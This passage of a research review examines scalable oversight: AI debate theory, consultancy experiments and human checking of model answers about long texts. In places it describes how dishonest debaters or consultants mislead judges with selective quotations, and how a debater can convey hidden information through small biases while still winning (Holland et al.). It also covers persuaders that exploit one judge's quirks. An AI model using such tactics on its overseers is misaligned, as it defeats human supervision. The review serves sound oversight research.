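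Experimenters still need to find questions that the model usually gets right. If GPT-5.4 answers about half of Oolong's questions correctly at 320,000 tokens, many failures in an oversight experiment will come from the model misreading the text rather than from the method of supervision. Shorter texts reduce this problem, since GPT-5.4 scored 71.8% at 10,000 tokens. A document of that length still takes half an hour to read, so a judge with five minutes could read only a sixth of it. Sandlund's results come from a model several generations old, and the rise in GraphWalks scores suggests that current models may well do better.

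As models get better at reading, they can catch details that the people writing the answer keys missed. Google DeepMind quotes a legal customer who found that Gemini 4 Argon had noticed a relevant detail missing from a human expert's key. This is a testimonial about a single evaluation, but grading against the incomplete key would have marked the better answer wrong.

Confirming a correct count takes a lot of work, but an incorrect count can be easy to refute. If the true number is 38, anyone who has found the missing contract can prove the model wrong by showing the manager one page. But someone has to find that page, and the manager needs to know how much to conclude if nobody does.

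## What can a judge check in theory while reading only a little?

A judge can read a single page of a thousand-page book and find out which of two models has miscounted something in it. This works if the models have to break their counts down step by step and one of them has counted correctly. Proofs of similar results exist for much harder questions, but they rest on assumptions that suit counting far better than interpretation.

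### Sorting claims by the work of checking them

A single quotation can refute the claim that no contract in the buyer's pile lets a customer cancel, but someone has to look for it. If the manager relies only on the model that made the claim, no such quotation will turn up, whether the claim is true or false. If a second model that is rewarded for finding such a clause searches the whole pile and finds none, the manager has some evidence that the claim is true. That evidence is stronger the better the second model is at searching.

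*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, sorts questions by how many statements the models must make before the judge can decide. The table applies this scheme to the contracts. Its last column gives the corresponding classes in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

| Statements by the models | Example of what the judge can settle | Class |
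|---|---|---|
| None | This clause mentions a sale | P |
| One: a piece of evidence | Some contract lets the customer cancel | NP |
| Two: a claim and a reply | Contract 212 has the longest notice period | Σ₂P |
| Many, growing with the size of the question | The contracts mention a sale 4,310 times | PSPACE |

A total is harder to check because it depends on every part of the text. A single quotation can neither prove nor refute it. Suppose the model answers "37 contracts" without naming them, and an opponent produces a contract with a right to cancel. The model can reply that it had already counted that one. The opponent can only challenge the answer effectively once the model has to break the total down.

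### Forty-seven or forty-six

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, have read a 1,024-page book that the judge has not read. Alice correctly claims that a character lights a cigarette 47 times, and Bob claims 46.

Each debater has to divide its total between the first and second halves of the book. Since the totals differ, the debaters must disagree about at least one half. They pick a half they disagree about, divide it in two, and repeat the process.

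| Round | Pages in dispute | Alice's count | Bob's count |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 21 + 26 = 47 | 21 + 25 = 46 |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | 15 + 11 = 26 | 14 + 11 = 25 |
| 3 | 513–768 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| 4 | 641–768 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 5 | 641–704 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 6 | 673–704 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 7 | 689–704 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 8 | 689–696 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
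| 9 | 693–696 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 10 | 693–694 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

After ten rounds, only page 694 is left. Alice says someone lights a cigarette on that page, and Bob says nobody does. The judge reads the page, finds the cigarette and decides for Alice. Reading the whole book at two minutes a page would have taken 34 hours. Besides reading that one page, the judge only has to check that each debater's numbers add up.

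Dividing the 46 differently would not have helped Bob. All of Alice's numbers are true, so Bob's number is false wherever they disagree, and following their disagreements always leads to a page that Bob has miscounted.

Page 694 proves that Bob is wrong but not that Alice is right. If the true count were 50, the judge would be choosing between two wrong answers. The case for debate is therefore that training models to win should push them toward counting correctly, since a debater with the true count cannot lose to one with a false count.

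Doubling the length of the book adds one round, and the judge still reads one page. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to some limit. Alice repeatedly splits the range in half, and Bob only says which half's count is false. If the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, about a thousand billion billion billion, the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge does some addition and checks whether a single number is prime.

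### How few bits are enough

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge needs to read. They treat the text as a string of n bits (zeros and ones) and the question as a function f that assigns the answer 0 or 1 to every possible text. Two debaters who know the text, one arguing for 0 and the other for 1, take turns writing as many bits as they like. The judge then reads individual bits from the text or from what the debaters wrote, and can choose each bit based on the ones already read.

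The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of lookups the judge needs so that the debater defending the correct answer can always win, whatever the text is and however the opponent argues. The length of the debate does not count toward this number.

Some functions depend on every bit of the text, meaning that for each position there is some text in which changing that bit alone changes the answer. One example is whether the number of ones is odd, which a judge working alone would have to read all n bits to answer. With debaters, the judge reads far fewer bits but must still be able to look up any of them. If the judge could never look up a particular bit, changing it could change the right answer without affecting who wins.

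This gives a lower bound on the number of lookups. A judge with ℓ lookups has one possible first location, at most two possible second locations (depending on the first answer), at most four third ones, and so on, for a total of at most 2^ℓ − 1. That total has to be at least n, so ℓ must be greater than log n, the power to which 2 must be raised to give n. For a text of 1,000,000 bits, 19 lookups can reach at most 524,287 locations and 20 can reach up to 1,048,575, so the judge needs at least 20.

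The upper bound comes from a technique called cross-examination. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If a circuit with s gates computes f, then log s + 3 lookups are enough. The debate runs as follows, with Alice arguing for 0 and Bob for 1:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
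2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, which takes log s bits, and then looks up that gate's output and its two inputs, which takes three more.
4. Bob wins if the output does not follow from the inputs, or if this is the final gate and Alice wrote 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the correct answer is 0, Alice can write down the true values, and Bob has no error to point out. If the correct answer is 1, correct steps starting from the real text lead to a final 1, so Alice can only end on a 0 by getting some gate wrong, and Bob names that gate.

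With a million gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and with a billion gates, 33. The judge uses most of these bits only to find where to look. The same is true of the book, since it takes exactly ten choices between two halves to single out one page in 1,024. Alice could have replaced the ten rounds with a running total after every page. Bob would then name a page where the total goes wrong, and the judge would read that page and the totals before and after it.

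The main theorem extends this to a very large class of questions called PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length n, such as n² or n³. An example is which player wins from a given position in a game of Go with a turn limit. The "/poly" means that the computer also gets extra information of similarly limited length, which can depend on the text's length but not on its content. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that PSPACE/poly consists of exactly those questions for which O(log n) lookups suffice, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log n.

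Half of the proof builds on Irving and colleagues' result that a judge who reads an entire debate can decide any question in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to the judge's own work. Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one step. If that calculation needs a circuit of n³ gates, which is 10¹⁸ for a million-bit text, the judge reads 63 bits. For the other half, they show that a judge with so few lookups can reach only a limited number of locations, so the debate can be short and the judge's whole procedure fits on the crib sheet.

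The paper's conclusion is that a judge needs around 20 queries for a million bits, however complex the problem is. This is a little optimistic, because 20 is the minimum for a function that depends on every bit. The proof guarantees only an upper limit that grows with the size of the calculation, as the 63 bits show, though it grows very slowly. Random spot checks would not reduce the number much, because a judge who is allowed to be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries, or 17 for a million bits.

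No person could judge anything from 20 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary computer text. In practice, the smallest useful piece is a sentence or a page. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not settle whether judging debates between actual language models takes as little reading as the theory predicts.

### Four pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues also ran the first experiment with a judge who sees very little. Debate is meant for models that reason better than the judge, but such models were scarce in 2018, so the experiment used debaters that had more information than the judge instead. Experiments with long documents make the same substitution.

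An image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset stood in for the hidden text. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. In the debate, an honest player named the true digit and a liar named another. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge decided which digit fitted the revealed pixels better. The players could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not misreport them. Both players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

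When the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won 85.2% of the time with four pixels and 88.9% with six. The task was harder than a single choice between two digits, because the liar tried all nine wrong digits for each image and won if any of them fooled the judge. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest player won only 59.7% of the time with four pixels and 74.4% with six.

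Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let players reveal only pixels that were part of the digit's strokes. An honest player could not disprove an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 has a line. Quotations from a hidden text have the same weakness when the question is about what the text lacks.

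The pixel game also leaves out claims about evidence the judge hasn't seen, which the counting debate mostly relies on. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyse games in which debaters can only reveal raw pieces of evidence. They prove that the truth wins if each debater can reveal as many pieces as the answer depends on. If debaters can reveal fewer, the error can be very large. If Alice and Bob could only show the judge pages, ten pages would never settle whether the total was 47. They need to make checkable claims about hundreds of pages the judge hasn't seen.

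Irving and colleagues tried this informally with people. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and could tell the judge anything about it, but each could reveal only one pixel. This limit rarely hurt players much, because an opponent who disputed a true statement about a pixel risked having that pixel revealed. Lying was extremely difficult once people knew how to play, although Irving and colleagues did not test this formally.

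A later version of the digit experiment casts doubt on how much the opponent contributed. The online post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* compares debate with a consultant that chooses its own answer and reveals all the evidence itself. With a judge trained only on random evidence, the strongest debaters settled on the true answer more often than the strongest consultant, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points across six sets of images. But debate's advantage disappeared when the judge was trained on the evidence each method produced and could see the proposed answers. On handwritten digits, the judge reached 94.4% accuracy with the consultant and at most 94.1% with debate.

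The post's explanation is that debate mainly stopped the models from exploiting quirks of an untrained judge. Images are also an easier test than books, because random pieces of a digit are often informative, while random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it. The post suggests that arguments may help most when the judge lacks computing power rather than evidence. If so, experiments with hidden texts could underestimate how much debate can help a judge who reasons less well than the models.

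### What the proofs take for granted

The counting debate works only if the judge reads the deciding page correctly. A judge with a 1% error rate would misread about ten of the book's 1,024 pages. Knowing which ones would let Bob miscount one of them and agree with Alice about every other page. Every disputed half would then contain that page, so the debate would end there. The judge therefore has to be reliable on every page, not just on average. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, which helps unless they all misread the same page.

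The judge must also be able to consult the original. Irving and colleagues point out that two models cannot usefully debate a coin toss if nobody shows the judge the coin. Verified quotations would nearly be enough to settle the cigarette count. The model that claims the higher number for page 694 has to quote the passage where the extra cigarette appears, and loses if it can't. But the quotation might leave out that the character was dreaming, so the judge needs to be able to check the surrounding text.

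Counting also requires a question with a fixed meaning. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give an example in *Writeup*, a report on research at OpenAI in 2019. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debater counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which includes 5 twice. If the opponent attacks the second count, the debater can say that "between" includes 5, and if the opponent attacks the addition, the debater can say that it doesn't. Bob could do the same with a cigarette that a character relights after it has gone out.

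Cross-examination was first introduced to fix this problem. The honest debater asks copies of the opponent whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. These copies have not seen the rest of the debate and cannot communicate with each other. If they agree that it excludes 5, the second count is false, and the honest debater attacks it. If they agree that it includes 5, both counts are true, and the honest debater attacks the step that adds them. If the copies disagree, the judge sees the contradiction.

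Finally, the honest debater has to be able to find the flaw. In the version where Alice does all the dividing, suppose she has miscounted one page and Bob has not read the book. Bob would have to guess in every round which half was false, and would reach the right page once in 1,024 debates. A model that has read the whole book can do better, but only if it has counted accurately, and earlier this year the leading models still could not always do that in long texts. In complicated reasoning, a flaw can be too hard for either debater to find, a problem known as obfuscated arguments. The PSPACE/poly theorem avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

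*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes two of these assumptions. The honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, and human judgments can be uncertain. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out as flawed. She has to estimate what share of human raters would agree, say three quarters. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge checks it by asking a sample of raters. The number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the review, as long as small shifts in individual judgments cannot add up to a different conclusion.

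There are two limits. Raters who are consistently wrong remain an unsolved problem. Also, a person with enough time must be able to check all of Alice's written reasoning, which rules out reasoning that a person could never follow. The manager's contracts meet this condition because the manager could read them in 50 hours.

### The theme of a novel

Now suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the novel's theme instead of its cigarettes. Alice answers "grief" and Bob answers "ambition". They could each name a theme for the first half and another for the second, but no rule combines these into a theme for the whole, because the last chapter can change what the first one was about. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that zooming in on one piece of evidence works perfectly when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but may not work in general.

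If the debaters zoomed in anyway, the judge might end up with a page on which a widow rearranges the furniture. Whether that page is about grief depends on the other 1,023 pages, so access to the original helps only a judge who reads a great deal of it. Two careful readers might also disagree about the page without either making a mistake, because "theme" has no fixed definition. An honest debater may find no false statement to attack, since everything the opponent quotes can be accurate and relevant. The judge could instead ask whether most chapters mention a death, which would suit the method well but is a different question.

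Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) address part of this difficulty in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They consider a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so at least a quarter of the papers on Alice's list do not belong there. Ten random checks would find at least one of these about 94% of the time. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Their rules let Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and he wins if the objection is correct. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without assuming something about how human judgment works.

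Even when the verdict is correct, debaters have a lot of freedom in what else they communicate to the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can keep winning while using small biases in its statements to convey something the judge never asked about. A debater can do something similar by choosing which true evidence to present and in what order. For example, a model could correctly tell the manager that 37 contracts contain a right to cancel, but use the three angriest customers as its examples and leave the manager with a worse opinion of the competitor than the contracts justify.

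## Does an AI assistant help a reader who is short of time?

The manager could skip the debate, question the model about the contracts, and check its replies against the pages. Bowman and colleagues tested this in 2022, using stories instead of contracts. People did much better with an assistant than without one, and better than the assistant did alone. Later studies suggest that the benefit depends on the kind of help. Readers catch more errors when the assistant directs them to the text than when it argues for its answer.

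### Five minutes with a story

Participants had five minutes to answer each four-option question about a 5,000-word story from QuALITY. A chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had the story in its context window but did not see the question unless the participant typed it in. Participants could also skim and search the story themselves.

Four people answered 100 questions this way, and then another 100 without the assistant. The weighted vote combines their answers and gives more weight to confident ones.

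| Who answered | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---:|
| People alone | 48.6 |
| People alone, weighted vote | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 86.0 |
| Readers with no time limit | 93.5 |

Voting hardly helped people who worked alone, but it added nine points when they had the assistant. A vote works well when those who are right are more confident than those who are wrong. People working alone averaged 38% confidence, though they got nearly half of the questions right. With the assistant, their average confidence was 75%, close to their accuracy. Even so, the vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 89 questions, and 12% of those answers were wrong.

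Participants found it most reliable to ask the assistant a question and then request a quotation that contained the answer. They could search the story to confirm that the quotation was real. If the assistant paraphrased instead, they could often search for an unusual term, such as "radium gun". Finding and reading a few lines takes only seconds.

This process could be rough. In one published conversation, the participant had to work out what a space patrolman called Dennis had lost, apart from money, by spending a night in the Jovian Chamber. The assistant replied that he had let a pirate escape, and quoted a passage that mentions his broken heart and damaged career but not the pirate. The participant then asked about details from the other options, such as whether Dennis had been mugged or gone into rehab, and chose the right answer. The four options made this easier by suggesting what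 to ask, but the manager has no such list.

The assistant was less useful for questions of interpretation, such as what the story's message was. Participants noticed that it tended to invent details or rely on very weak hints in the text when answering these questions. Searching the text also helps less with them, because a story's message rarely appears in any one sentence.

### The participant who did not need help

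The experiment was easier than real supervision in one respect, because participants learned the correct answer after each question and could find out which ways of questioning the assistant worked. A supervisor gets no such feedback when only the model has read the text. The feedback probably raised scores only slightly, since average accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But participants may have learned the most useful lessons in the first few questions.

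The fifth participant is a bigger problem for the timed design. Bowman and colleagues excluded this person, who had scored 89% working alone, which was better than the other four people's weighted vote with the assistant. The participant was apparently a speed-reader, although the researchers could not entirely rule out cheating. Including this score would have raised the average for people working alone from 49% to 57%.

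Reading the whole story in five minutes requires a speed of 1,000 words a minute, four times the speed assumed for the manager. The same time limit can therefore create a large information gap for one person and none for another. Experimenters could reduce this problem by testing each participant on other stories first and adjusting the time limit. They could also use longer texts, since even at 1,000 words a minute the manager would read only 60,000 words in an hour, or 8% of the contracts.

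### Knowing an answer and checking one

Bowman and colleagues' other task used specialised exam questions from MMLU, with no text to consult and no time limit. People alone scored 57.2%, the model alone scored 65.6% at best, and people with the model scored 75.4%. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) argues that this success may have had a different cause from the success with the stories.

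Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that longer ones were associated with more errors on MMLU. Participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best on questions where they sent none. The researchers suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

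By a rough calculation, this strategy could explain the whole gain. If people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, they score 57%. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model gets 57% of those questions right (its overall score when asked directly), they score about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. They could reach that score without noticing any of the model's mistakes. The conversation lengths don't prove that participants did this, since hard questions may take longer to discuss. But a gain of this kind would shrink as models learned more of what people know.

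On QuALITY, conversations were about equally long whether participants answered correctly or not, averaging 4.53 and 4.54 messages (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*, the extended version of the paper). Recchia and colleagues attribute this to participants being unable to know the answers beforehand, since the questions were about stories they had not read.

The two tasks therefore test different aspects of oversight. On MMLU, participants can use their own knowledge, but where they have none, they can only check whether the assistant's replies are consistent. One participant asked in separate conversations which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The assistant twice rejected the correct answer, authoritarian leadership, and the participant chose democratic leadership. On QuALITY, participants can check a disputed answer against a story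 they are able to understand, which puts them much closer to the manager's situation.

However, the QuALITY score alone doesn't prove that people checked the model's answers. They might have found some answers by skimming and accepted the model's answers for the rest. The same rough calculation gives 72% for this strategy, or 77% if their questions to the model brought out its best performance. But skimming would have used up much of the five minutes, and people's low confidence when working alone suggests that they seldom knew when they had found the answer. Their requests for quotations are better evidence of checking than the score is.

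### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with two-option questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In the first, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. People who had an open conversation with the model scored 69%, and those who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73%. Reading both arguments helped on the questions that the model got wrong, but neither group did better overall than the model alone.

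People had more time in the main experiment. Each of 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. 75% of the answers were correct. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look into. This group scored 73%, and the group without suggestions scored 74%. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

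Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Finding no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong. These searches often would not have, because the subjects were difficult and experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to help. The manager could easily make the same mistake after reading a random 2% of the contracts and finding no right to cancel.

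These null results mainly reflect a lack of ability, since 20 minutes online is not enough time to learn surgery. They don't show that an assistant is useless to a reader who could understand the relevant page. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested.

### An assistant that looks for flaws

An assistant can also search for mistakes in an answer instead of defending it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting. The texts were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, which takes six to twelve minutes to read. Evaluators had no time limit but were told to read only as much as they needed to list the summary's flaws. Some also saw eight model-written criticisms, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

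Evaluators with this help listed about 50% more flaws. To check that these were real, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The summary writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid when evaluators had help and 73% when they did not. So the extra criticisms were about as accurate as the others, although most of the additional flaws were minor.

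This kind of help suits the manager's problem because a criticism can point to the one page that refutes an answer. But evaluators who had this help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found no clear sign that, as models grew larger, their criticisms caught up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A model may recognize that a summary is flawed without explaining the flaw to the person checking it.

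### Passages, explanations and highlights

More recent experiments compare ways of helping people check answers about documents. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge a model's answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation from a model told to justify the answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the averages in the other columns.

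| What participants saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy (%) | Answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers caught (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 71.5 | about 74 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1 | 64.7 | about 81 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 86.5 | about 41 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but they don't show a large difference in the kinds of errors people made. Participants who read explanations accepted nearly all the correct answers and more than half of the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers accepted matters more for oversight, because a supervisor who approves almost everything will look accurate as long as the model is usually right.

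Highlighting can have a similar effect. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students had up to two minutes to check each of a model's answers to short mathematics and reading questions. With highlights on the facts each answer relied on, the students took 47 seconds on average instead of 62. They recognised 84% of correct answers, up from 79%, but only 55% of wrong ones, down from 72%. The highlights seem to have made both right and wrong answers look better supported.

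In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that when people check facts on the web, showing them a model's evidence is safer than also showing its reasoning and verdict. On the cases where the model was least sure, raters were right 69.3% of the time alone and 73.3% when they saw the model's search results and selected quotations. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict made raters less accurate when the model was wrong, but the evidence alone did not. The benefit of showing only the evidence disappeared once the raters had more practice, so help that works for beginners may add little for experienced reviewers.

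Evidence helps only the people who read it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants clicked on sources 63.8% of the time in a think-aloud study, but only 25.8% in an online experiment. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that people engage with sources much more when the evidence appears next to the answer instead of behind a link. If the evidence is inadequate, people may go back to searching by keyword. This often happened in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), where eight people checked answers about legal, police, scientific and financial documents.

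Even readers who become suspicious of a model's answer may not act on their suspicion. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers a tool that linked each claim in a model's answer to evidence in scientific papers and marked claims without support. The researchers trusted the model less with this tool than with ordinary citations, but they changed no more of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this partly to time pressure and the mental effort of the task.

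Answers that combine several parts of a document remain the hardest to check. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the type of help did not clearly affect accuracy on simple answers, such as where a study took place. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with a model's explanation, and probably than those with three paragraphs. A few passages can support every item on a list even when the list is incomplete, as with the 37 contracts.

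## Does debate help a judge who cannot see the text?

When the text is hidden, judges who hear two debaters choose the right answer more often than judges who hear a single consultant. The passages the debaters find seem to contribute more to this improvement than their arguments.

Nearly all the evidence comes from QuALITY's stories. The experimenters reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so random guessing scores 50%.

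### Arguments alongside an open story

The first two experiments found no benefit. Both used a timed design, so judges could open the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to read stories and defend an assigned answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three short excerpts as evidence. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 50 cents if it was wrong and 10 cents if it was correct, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

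The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, enough to read 375 words at 250 words a minute. Some had only the story, some also had excerpts for both answers, and some had the excerpts and the arguments. On the half or so of the questions with the most tempting wrong options, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

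Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the two writers never answered each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. Judges who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the exchange helped.

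These comparisons were demanding because even the judges without arguments had the best excerpts that two motivated readers, one for each answer, could find. The arguments could add only the writers' reasoning.

### What a verified quotation proves

Later experiments hid the story from the judge and, like Kenton and colleagues' study, used a program to check quotations. Debaters marked each quotation, and the program searched the story for the exact words. Judges were told to trust only the quotations it found. In Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), even a harmless copying error made a quotation count as unverified.

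The program can establish that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater claims. For example, one question in the two-turn experiment is about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off a group of people. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters who are after the group.

The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The quotation is genuine, and the writer defending the correct answer also used it. The counter-argument included a line the first writer had left out, in which the ship explains that its masters "merely wish to question and examine" the passengers.

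If the judge in this case cannot open the story, both answers rest on the same verified line after the opening statements. The honest debater has to know that the second line exists, realise that it undermines the bounty-hunter answer, and use part of a limited quotation allowance on it. The judge then only has to compare two lines.

A lone consultant defending the bounty hunters never has to mention the second line. If the judge asks who the masters are, the consultant can answer with another genuine quotation, such as one that compares the passengers to "rabbits in a snare". The judge can keep asking questions but does not know what to ask for.

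### Human debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotation, so the two debaters together could quote at most 1.8% of an average story. A consultant had the same total allowance as two debaters. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for every extra round.

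Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4, and revealed 3.5% of the story instead of 5.8%. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates had begun.

The judges' mistakes fit the example of the alien ship. In 52% of wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater did not use the evidence well. A quarter of the wrong debate verdicts came after a single round, before either side could answer the other. These percentages are rough, since judges made only about 25 mistakes with each method.

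Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 supplied less than half as much new quoted text per round as people did. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers, so judges had little need of an opponent to expose them. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

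### More persuasive models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not seen the story chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. This improved the debates, which had three rounds and at most 900 words in total. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

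| What the judge had | Model judge (%) | Human judges (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the question and options | 48 | 60 |
| One consultant | 54 | 78 |
| A debate | 76 | 88 |
| The whole story | 92.5 | about 89 or more |

The last human figure is an estimate based on the untimed readers in Pang and colleagues' study. The comparison used only 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy with every model judge on a larger set of 400. On that set, debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and one that could read the whole story.

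Human judges also had a good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. A manager could use a confidence threshold like this to decide which answers need a closer look.

Khan and colleagues then held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models using different ways of selecting or revising arguments. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the greater its advantage when defending the correct answer. More persuasive debaters therefore made judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is encouraging because developers can measure persuasiveness without knowing the right answers.

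The result may depend partly on the models' earlier training. Some models gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues do not know whether debate would work with models willing to deceive.

In a test of which part of a debate helped most, the model judge did best when debaters could show only quotations, worse when they could add arguments, and worse still when they could use arguments but no quotations. Similarly, Parrish and colleagues' judges benefited from excerpts but not from arguments.

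### Debaters trained by playing against themselves

Picking the best of 16 arguments does not change the debater. In self-play training, one model argues both sides, and training rewards whichever side the judge prefers.

Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 this way. Each side made one statement without seeing the other's. A separate judge model learned from the correct answers at the same time, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions and options scored about 67%, so the statements added roughly 11 points by the end of training. But stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts, so the rise from 73.1% seems to have come mainly from training the judge.

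In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to debate without changing the judge. Self-play raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points on 433 questions, although the debater's training did not use the correct answers. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much text. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge did not make it more accurate. They became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech had already appeared in the first.

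The trained consultants also seem to have learned what persuaded one particular judge. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the judge with GPT-4o, the ranking of debaters hardly changed (a correlation of 0.98), but the ranking of consultants changed a lot (0.51).

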